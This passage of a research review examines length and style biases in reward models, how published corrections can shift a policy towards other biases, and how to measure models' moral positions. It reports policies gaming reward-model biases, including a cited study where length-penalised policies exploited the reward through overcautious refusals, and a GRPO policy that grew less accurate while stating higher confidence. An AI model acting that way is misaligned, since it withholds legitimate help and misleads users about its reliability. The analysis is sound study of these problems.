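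Their remedy compares the same answer under two prompts. If the chosen answer has 120 words, they add "in 50 words or less" to the prompt, and the answer should now score lower. If the rejected answer has 80 words, they add "in 100 words or less", and it should score higher. With x₁ as the prompt whose limit the chosen answer breaks and x₂ as the one whose limit the rejected answer meets, the added loss is

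−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

where λ balances the two parts. Both sides of each comparison contain the same text, so length alone cannot predict the label. The reward model has to learn how length relates to the request. Both parts are necessary, because with only the first, for example, a model could learn that any length limit lowers the score. When the team dropped either part, accuracy fell to between 50% and 59%.

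An older method, ODIN (2024), gives the reward model two outputs, one meant to capture length and the other quality. Like the extra component that Shen and colleagues trained, the length output draws the length signal away from the quality score. Cai and colleagues compared the methods on pairs they had rewritten so that length no longer predicted the preferred answer. Average accuracy across six models was 58% for ordinary reward models, 62% for ODIN and 71% for the response-conditioned ones.

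The new reward models also produced better policies, though the result is less impressive than their accuracy suggests. A Qwen policy trained against the ordinary reward model won 40% of comparisons with its starting model. Training against the response-conditioned reward model raised this to 49%, still not a majority, with answers less than half as long.

The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and Cai and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It also requires the developer to name a feature that can be requested in a prompt. But it teaches the reward model to favor responses that stay within a user's length limit, which most other corrections do not.

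### Removing a feature inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a trained reward model by editing its internal activations, the numbers from which its last layer computes the score. To find the direction for length, they average the activations for padded correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. For an answer with activations h, they replace h with

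h − (p · h)p.

If the last layer computes the score as w · h, this subtracts (w · p)(p · h). The first factor measures how much the reward model rewards the feature, and the second how strongly the answer shows it. The score therefore stays the same if the answer lacks the feature or the reward model gives the feature no weight.

Removing the length direction narrowed the score gap between padded and concise solutions, both in reward models that favoured padding and in those that penalised it. A fixed length penalty would have made the second group worse. After the hedging direction was removed, a reward model still scored direct answers higher on questions it had answered correctly, but it now scored hedged answers higher on questions it had answered wrongly. Fein and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

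The method needs a named feature and a modest number of matched examples, but no retraining. It relies on one direction capturing the bias. Agreement with the user is harder to capture this way because it depends on how the answer relates to what the user said.

SteerRM works at a finer scale, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many more specific features. It finds the features linked to Markdown formatting and suppresses them while the reward model scores an answer. According to *Patterning in Practice*, SteerRM's best result in its main tests was a gain of 10.3 points on RM-Bench's hard setting, with a loss of 5.5 points on the easy setting. Reweighting with separate subject targets achieved a similar result on a different reward model. SteerRM doesn't require retraining, but it does need a suitable autoencoder for the model and a list of features to suppress.

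### Length terms in the training objective

The simplest change to RLHF subtracts a penalty of α points per token from the reward, so that the policy maximises

average [r(x, y) − α · length(y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

Park and colleagues carried this penalty over to DPO. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty in the policy's objective gives the loss

−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] + α[length(chosen) − length(rejected)]).

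The last term makes the policy learn less from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen. Suppose α is 0.005 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.38 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter. Without this term, both weights would be 0.5.

The term worked well in Park and colleagues' tests but was less reliable in Cai and colleagues' comparison. Win rates rose for all four models, though by only 0.1 points for one. Answers from the two models already trained to follow instructions became 10% to 13% shorter, but those from the two base models became 7% to 13% longer.

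Tulu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, instead uses length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

−log σ((β / length(chosen)) log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − (β / length(rejected)) log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

In ordinary DPO, an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02, the sum rises by 4 for a 200-token answer and by 2 for a 100-token answer. Dividing the sum by length makes both gains 0.02, so an answer doesn't get a larger reward just for having more tokens. But the preference labels don't change, so if annotators preferred longer answers, the policy can still learn to favour the content and style that make answers long.

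All of these terms require the developer to identify length as a spurious feature in advance, and the two penalties also require a value for α. A poor choice of α could shift moral positions as well as length. In the invented example of the comforting lie, a penalty of 0.002 points per token exactly cancels the reward model's bias, and the share of condemning answers returns from 77% to 50%. A penalty of 0.003 lowers the share to 35%, and 0.004 lowers it to 23%, so the policy leans as far towards permitting the lie as it originally leaned towards condemning it.

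## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a length correction of the right size can make a policy worse. Surface features correlate with each other as well as with quality, so removing the reward for length can change how much a policy hedges, flatters or refuses. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where a correction removes one bias and optimisation shifts to a correlated feature. They cite a precedent in image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one shortcut made it rely more on another.

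### Why a correction can pass its test and still fail

Developers usually correct for length by estimating how strongly the score depends on it in a fixed set of answers, then subtracting the estimate. When they check the corrected scores on similar answers, the dependence on length is close to zero by construction. But training optimises the policy on answers it generates itself, where length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

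A simplified version of the paper's mathematical model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with a weight of 1 on each, although only quality matters. Measure each feature in standard deviations, and let the reference model's answers be normally distributed. Training then shifts the average of feature j by

(1/β) · sum over features k of (correlation of j with k) · (weight on k).

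Suppose β is 1, quality is unrelated to length or confidence, and those two features have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers hedge more.

| Shift in the average | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Reward without length | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |

Removing length from the reward doubles the shift towards confidence, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. The reward for length had indirectly rewarded hedging, which limited the shift. Answers also end up shorter than the reference model's, because confident answers tend to be short.

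Lamparth and colleagues describe this as freed optimisation pressure moving to another feature. That description is misleading for this model, because confidence would not change if it were uncorrelated with length. It fits best-of-n better, because a winner is always picked and the other features have more influence on the choice once length is removed. With three independent and equally weighted features, removing length makes the winner's average lead 22% larger in both confidence and quality.

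### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. They check whether true quality rose and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature moved | Another spurious feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
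| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality. A developer can distinguish these causes by trying different fractions of the correction. If some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

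The outcome can also depend on which preference data the developer used to fit the correction. For example, a length correction fitted on human preferences may succeed where one fitted on a language-model judge's preferences fails.

### The limits of a fixed test set

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof pairs the reward from the example above with four reference models that differ only in how length correlates with the other features. The table shows the effect of removing length from the reward, with β = 1 and, for the third case, one of the values the proof allows.

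| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same test answers, original scores and corrected scores, so accuracy, win rate and every other test metric must also be the same. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help tell the cases apart, because the outcome depends on a reference model that the test set does not include.

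Confidence falls in the case of harmful substitution. The definition counts changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made a policy less overconfident would count as substitution if quality fell for some other reason. If length and confidence are negatively correlated, the same proof gives the more worrying case, where confidence rises.

The theorem applies only when the test answers differ from the reference model's own. If they are the reference model's answers and β is known, a developer can weight each one by exp(score / β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

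Test scores can still be useful, since the theorem shows only that they can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-n and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. However, reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

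A correction can also cause problems by changing the scale of the scores. If it halves every score, the ranking of answers and the accuracy stay the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. In the model above, the policy then moves only half as far from the reference model.

A companion theorem states that the developer has enough evidence if they examine answers from both policies, the one optimised for the original reward and the one optimised for the corrected reward, and measure the change in true quality and in every spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, researchers have to use accuracy or win rates in place of true quality, and a feature missing from their list can change without anyone noticing. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two reference models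 from different families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To see whether substitution occurs in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork Llama reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

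score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an answer 30 tokens longer than another had to score 2.4 points higher to earn the same reward. That is about as much as this reward model adds for invented details.

The team trained four policies for each value of λ, each with a different random seed, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each response also included an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

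| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped after the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

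The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. But at λ = 8 the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Sycophancy, measured in the last row, did not change significantly. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the drop in trivia accuracy and the rise in confidence.

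The reward model may explain why confidence rose. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. A length penalty discourages hedging, and a reward model with this bias provides no incentive to restore the hedges.

However, most of the added overconfidence came from a fall in accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points at λ = 0 and by 43 at λ = 8. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and rising confidence for the other 4. The experiment does not show that a bias towards confidence caused the errors, and Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change.

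A length penalty can also reduce accuracy directly. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty on long reasoning lowered a model's accuracy on the CL-bench test from 24.6% to 20.9%, possibly because some tasks need many steps of reasoning. If something similar happened on TriviaQA, the result would be mainly an overcorrection, with a small rise in confidence.

The result also counts as substitution only if confidence is a spurious feature, which Lamparth and colleagues assume. Before the penalty, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 72% of the time, so confidence carried some information about correctness. If confidence is relevant to quality, the result is overcorrection under their own classification. Accuracy fell whichever label applies, but the size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ =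 8. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### How pooled and within-prompt correlations can part

A correction can even fail on the feature it targets. The calibration method of Huang and colleagues fits one curve to a whole dataset, so it removes the correlation pooled across prompts. Best-of-n and policy training compare answers to the same prompt, so they are affected by the within-prompt correlation, which may remain.

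Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts. One prompt asks how to reset a password, and the other asks what caused the First World War. For both, the model gives the highest score to the answer of medium length.

| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| Password | 150 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Password | 250 | 1 | 1 |
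| War | 250 | 6 | 6 |
| War | 350 | 7 | 5.5 |
| War | 450 | 6 | 3 |

Within each prompt, the original scores have no correlation with length. The pooled correlation is 0.76 because the prompt about the war has longer answers and higher scores. A straight line fitted to all six answers rises by 0.015 points per word. Subtracting this trend, centered on the average length of 250 words, reduces the pooled correlation to zero. But the within-prompt correlation falls from 0 to −0.93, and the shortest answer to each prompt now has the highest score.

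The reward model had no length bias when comparing answers to the same prompt, but the correction gave it a bias towards short answers because it treated the five-point gap between the prompts as an effect of length. That gap does not affect training, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring both score and length relative to each prompt's average before fitting the correction. In this example, the fitted slope would then be zero and the scores would not change.

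Lamparth and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in real reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and used five reward models to pick the best answer before and after correction. The corrections were calibration and the probe removal of Fein and colleagues, which deletes a length direction from the reward model's activations. The length-adjusted win rates below compare the answers picked after correction with those picked before it, so a figure above 50% is an improvement.

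| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After calibration | After probe removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
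| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. That average ignores direction, and three of the reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Probe removal cut the within-prompt average to 0.035 and improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

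On grade-school mathematics problems, calibration pushed the four newer reward models towards longer answers instead. One likely reason is that harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve of score against length slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length. After calibration, the share of the Allen Institute model's selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Probe removal changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points for the newer models and raised it from 32.8% to 36.4% for DeBERTa.

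The within-prompt correlation is still a poor guide to whether a correction helps. Calibration improved the small Qwen model's win rate even though it gave the model the strongest preference for short answers in the table. Probe removal almost eliminated the Allen Institute model's correlation but produced the lowest win rate of all. This may be partly because the length adjustment in these win rates is imperfect.

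Huang and colleagues found that calibrated scores trained better policies, but they used different reward models, so these results do not contradict theirs. Calibration may work well for reward models that strongly favour longer answers to the same prompt, and badly for newer ones that have little of this bias left to remove. Lamparth and colleagues also used calibration at its default strength, without tuning it for each reward model. Their re-test did not measure confidence or any other untargeted feature, so it shows that corrections can fail but not that they cause substitution.

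### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show a clean success. In five, true quality apparently fell in at least one setting. These five include the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, whose failures appeared only in the re-test. Twelve reported better answers from the policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

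Many of these methods may work well, but the survey shows a gap in the evidence. Some of the five methods with a failure did better in other settings, as probe removal did for four of the five reward models. The most serious omission is that none of the surveyed works measured how confident the trained policy's answers were, although a length correction is likely to affect this.

More recent work has begun to provide the missing measurements. *BiasReducer* (2026) combines corrections for several features of a reward model and tests them with best-of-n and GRPO, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a Qwen model as policies. It reports less verbosity and less sycophancy with no loss of quality. Removing one bias therefore does not always strengthen another, at least among the features a developer tracks.

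### Possible effects on moral positions

A length correction might also change a model's moral positions, but this is an inference, because Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether a correction changes a policy's moral verdicts.

The inference rests on the same mechanism as the change in confidence. In the invented example of the comforting lie, answers that condemn the lie are 30 tokens longer, which earns them 0.06 points. Suppose answers that permit the lie are more confident, which earns them 0.04 points. The two biases partly cancel, leaving the condemning answers 0.02 points ahead. At β = 0.05, a policy that began evenly split condemns the lie 60% of the time. An exact length correction removes the 0.06 points and leaves the permitting answers 0.04 points ahead. The policy then condemns the lie only 31% of the time, which is further from the original even split than it was without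 the correction.

Whether correcting one bias strengthens another in practice depends on how length, confidence and moral position are related in the policy's own answers. In the Reddit measurement, answers endorsing a poster at fault were shorter, which suggests that some such relationships exist. Correcting for length might also increase refusals. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a length penalty still exploited the reward, through overcautious refusals. That study did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy. If a policy began to refuse moral questions for this reason, a researcher could mistake the refusals for neutrality or moral caution.

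## Corrections to measurements of values

Corrections to training can leave biases in place or create new ones, so researchers need measurements that still work on a biased model. They can adjust statistically for a surface feature after collecting the answers, or design the questions so that the feature favours neither position. Most of the statistical methods come from leaderboards, which rank models by how often a judge prefers their answers.

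### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, a version of GPT-4. A language-model judge estimates the probability that each answer beats the baseline's, and the average is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length could easily change the win rate. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

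Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

The θ terms are the two models' overall strengths. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms measure how much each model's results depend on difficulty. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little from being even longer.

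To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average what remains over all the instructions:

100 × average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers to a baseline model's if both were the same length. With this correction, the baseline model's own win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was told to be concise or detailed. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. Three open models with long answers each fell eight places. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, only 38 models appeared on both leaderboards, and the improvement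 fell just short of statistical significance.

The group that then ran Chatbot Arena made a similar correction to its own ranking, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, and the group added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · Z).

Z contains the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. The group calculates each difference as (A − B) / (A + B), then rescales it. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens is 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The adjusted ranking uses only the β values, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero.

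Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. When the group left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer. The full adjustment moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 10th, GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th.

Both methods are still in use. Researchers report length-controlled win rates when they compare ways of training a policy, as in *RainbowPO* (2024). Arena, the company that now runs the site, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added terms for two more biases in May 2026: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. In August 2025 it had made the unadjusted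 ranking the default for search, because style had different effects there. A style coefficient estimated on general chat may likewise be wrong for moral questions.

### When the outcome is a moral position

A leaderboard judge compares two finished answers, so their length can influence its choice. Length can also influence a reward model's scores for two ready-made moral answers, so a researcher can adjust those scores for length in much the same way.

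When a model writes its own answer, it produces the verdict and the length together, and the verdict may determine how much it writes. A regression of verdicts on length shows which verdicts usually accompany answers of a given length, but not what the model would have concluded if it had written more or less. Testing that requires changing the length, for example by asking the same model for 50 words and for 200, though the instruction itself may affect the verdict.

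A single moral answer has no baseline answer to match in length, so the researcher must choose the length at which to compare models, and that choice can affect the result. The correction is also harder to check. Dubois and colleagues could compare their adjusted ranking with human votes, but nobody has an independent record of a model's values.

Regression is least reliable when it predicts results for answer lengths that the model rarely writes. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and keeping only the strong ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to brevity, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on φ reduced it to 12.2%. The same error could occur with moral questions without any manipulation. If a model's short answers are mostly refusals, the regression may treat refusing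 as an effect of brevity and predict opinions that the model never gives.

Some researchers change the measure instead. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) counts moral vocabulary in models' explanations with a dictionary, then repeats the analysis with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text expresses each moral value. The patterns were similar, so differences in word counts probably did not create them. But a longer explanation also has more room to express each value at least once, so the classifier may share some of the dictionary's bias.

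### Over-adjustment

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a step through which the model affects the judge. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, but adjusting for a mediator also removes whatever real effect passes through it. If a moral position takes more words to defend, length is partly a mediator:

position → reasons → score

reasons → length → score

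padding → length → score

The position an answer defends determines how many reasons it needs. Those reasons raise the score directly, but they also make the answer longer. Padding makes answers longer too, so a regression on length cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of padding.

Suppose a reward model scores answers about whether someone may break a promise to help a stranger. It gives 1 point for each sound reason and, because of a length bias, 0.002 points for each token. Each reason takes 50 tokens. Answers in favour of breaking the promise give three reasons on average, and answers against give two. The answers in favour score 1.1 points higher on average, with 1 point from the extra reason and 0.1 from the length bias. A good correction would remove only the 0.1 points caused by the length bias.

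If answers vary in how many reasons they give and none contain padding, the regression gives an effect of 0.022 points per token. Adjusting for the 50-token gap then removes the whole lead. The table compares this with two other ways of estimating the effect of length.

| Estimate of the length effect | Points per token | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | none | 1.1 |
| Regression, no padding | 0.022 | 0 |
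| Regression, padding causes half the variance in length | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| Rewritten answers, same reasons at different lengths | 0.002 | 1.0 |

The rewritten answers give the right result because only their length changes. If a researcher doesn't count a reward for extra reasons as a moral preference either, they should match the answers by number of reasons instead of number of words.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem on its leaderboard. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better, so the group planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. Arena later extended the method to emotional tone and again warned that the analysis is observational.

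### Matched options and crossed questions

Researchers can avoid much of this adjustment by writing the options themselves and giving two positions the same number of words and reasons, much as Hu and colleagues match answers with references of similar length. Padding the shorter option is a poor way to match lengths, because the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave padded answers lower scores. It is safer to present each position in both a long and a short version, as *EVALUESTEER* does.

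Option order, labels and question wording can still affect forced choices. A full crossing combines both option orders, both label assignments, and two wordings, one asking whether the model approves and the other whether it opposes, to make eight versions of each dilemma. If a model endorses an action 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60% and the effect of order is 40 points. Shaw and colleagues averaged over both orders and limited replies to three tokens. The full crossing also shows which feature causes a bias, as in Huang's study of yes-or-no answers.

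Averaging over opposite wordings recovers the direction of a position better than its strength. In the logistic formula that Huang uses, a model with a stance of 0.2 and a transition width of 0.2 endorses the action 73% of the time if wording doesn't affect it. With a susceptibility of 0.8, it endorses the action 99% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other. The average is 52%, so a model with a definite leaning looks undecided.

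### Verdicts from a single token

Reading the model's verdict from a single token removes response length and layout entirely. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do large language models rank moral values?* to test whether models' choices fit any ranking of moral principles. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each showing a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option as its first token, rather than sampling answers. They repeated the test at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

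A ranking requires transitivity, which means that if a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking predicted the more probable choice in every pair. Only eight sets met the stricter requirement that each of those choices have a probability of at least 90%. In 13 sets, the probabilities were consistent with a model that samples from several different rankings.

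Seven principles make 21 pairs. If a model chose at random within each pair, only about one set of 21 choices in 416 would fit a ranking, so finding 36 such sets out of 60 shows real structure. However, that structure may reflect the order of the options rather than moral preferences. If the researcher prints every pair in the order of one fixed list, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the two options in every pair will reverse that ranking.

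Wasson and colleagues found that the order of the options had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the options changed the ranking or how the choices violated transitivity. This measure is strict, because it counts a change even when two nearly equal principles trade places in the ranking. But some changes were much larger. In one set, Grok ranked a violation of physical care as the worst of the seven with the options in one order and as the second least bad with them reversed.

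When the team averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual ones. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact, but it could also be a common tendency that order effects and the details of particular cases obscure in the individual sets. The result is a good reason to report how much the sets disagree, but it isn't an argument against averaging over order alone, because the average also combined six different groups of cases.

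However, the first token comes before any reasoning, and the team ran all five models in configurations without reasoning. Models that can elaborate before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, so a first-token verdict may not match the advice users receive.

### Several formats and several judges

Every format has weaknesses, so a researcher can put the same dilemma to a model in several formats. Huang's stance estimates typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 across 24 versions of the rating questions, far less than the largest biases in the yes-or-no answers. Ratings are therefore a useful check on forced choices, and both are useful checks on open answers, where length has the most influence.

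A comparison of formats should elicit the same judgment in each, whereas Nair and Wang compared decisions with lists of arguments. If a model's verdict on a single dilemma changes between a rating and an essay, the format is more likely to be the cause.

Open-ended answers need a judge, and judges that rank models identically can still give them different scores. Dubois and colleagues had three language models judge the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. But Mistral Large's win rate against the baseline was 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged itself. Judges could similarly disagree about how often a model shows concern for fairness, even if they all rank the models identically.

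Judges may also share a preference for long answers. Huang tested the judges by reversing the order of the options, replacing the option labels with neutral ones and having the judges repeat their judgments, and checked difficult cases by hand. It would also be useful to give each judge the same answer with and without padding, since a change in the recorded position would show that the judge is responding to length.

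### An experiment on preference data

Better measurements can show that a model's position is stable, but not that preference data produced it. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could train two copies of the same starting model, one on the original preference pairs, in which the chosen answers are longer on average, and the other on the same pairs edited so that length no longer predicts the choice, either overall or among moral questions.

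Editing pairs is better than discarding them, because discarding changes which questions and positions the model sees. The researcher would need to check that the edits did not change any verdicts or make the chosen answers more confident or more heavily formatted. As a further test, the researcher could train a third copy on pairs in which the chosen answers are shorter. If length is the cause, its positions should move in the opposite direction.

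All the copies would then answer the same dilemmas in three formats (single-token choices, ratings and open answers). A difference between copies in every format would suggest that the model's position had changed, while a difference only in the open answers would suggest an effect of style or of the judge. Before training, the researcher should also record which verdict gets the longer answers on each dilemma. A preference for longer answers may push the model towards condemning one act and permitting another, and these shifts could cancel out in an overall average.

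To detect a difference of 5 percentage points near 50%, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

independent dilemmas. Giving both models the same dilemmas reduces the number. If their verdicts differ on 20% of the dilemmas, about 630 are enough. Asking the same question repeatedly does not replace new dilemmas. Huang, for example, treats the dilemma and not the trial as the unit of analysis, with at most 18 in any comparison.

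Training results also vary with the random seed. Suppose the rate of condemnation has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs on identical data. Even with unlimited dilemmas, the researcher would need about seven runs on each version of the data to detect a 5-point difference with the same power. With only one run on each, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Singhal and colleagues balanced preference pairs for length but measured reward and answer quality, not moral positions. *Value Drifts* tracked positions through preference training without varying the length balance. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of an open model before and after DPO. Win rates rose more against fixed references than against references of similar length, so length had inflated the apparent gain in quality. Hu and colleagues did not measure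 the models' values.
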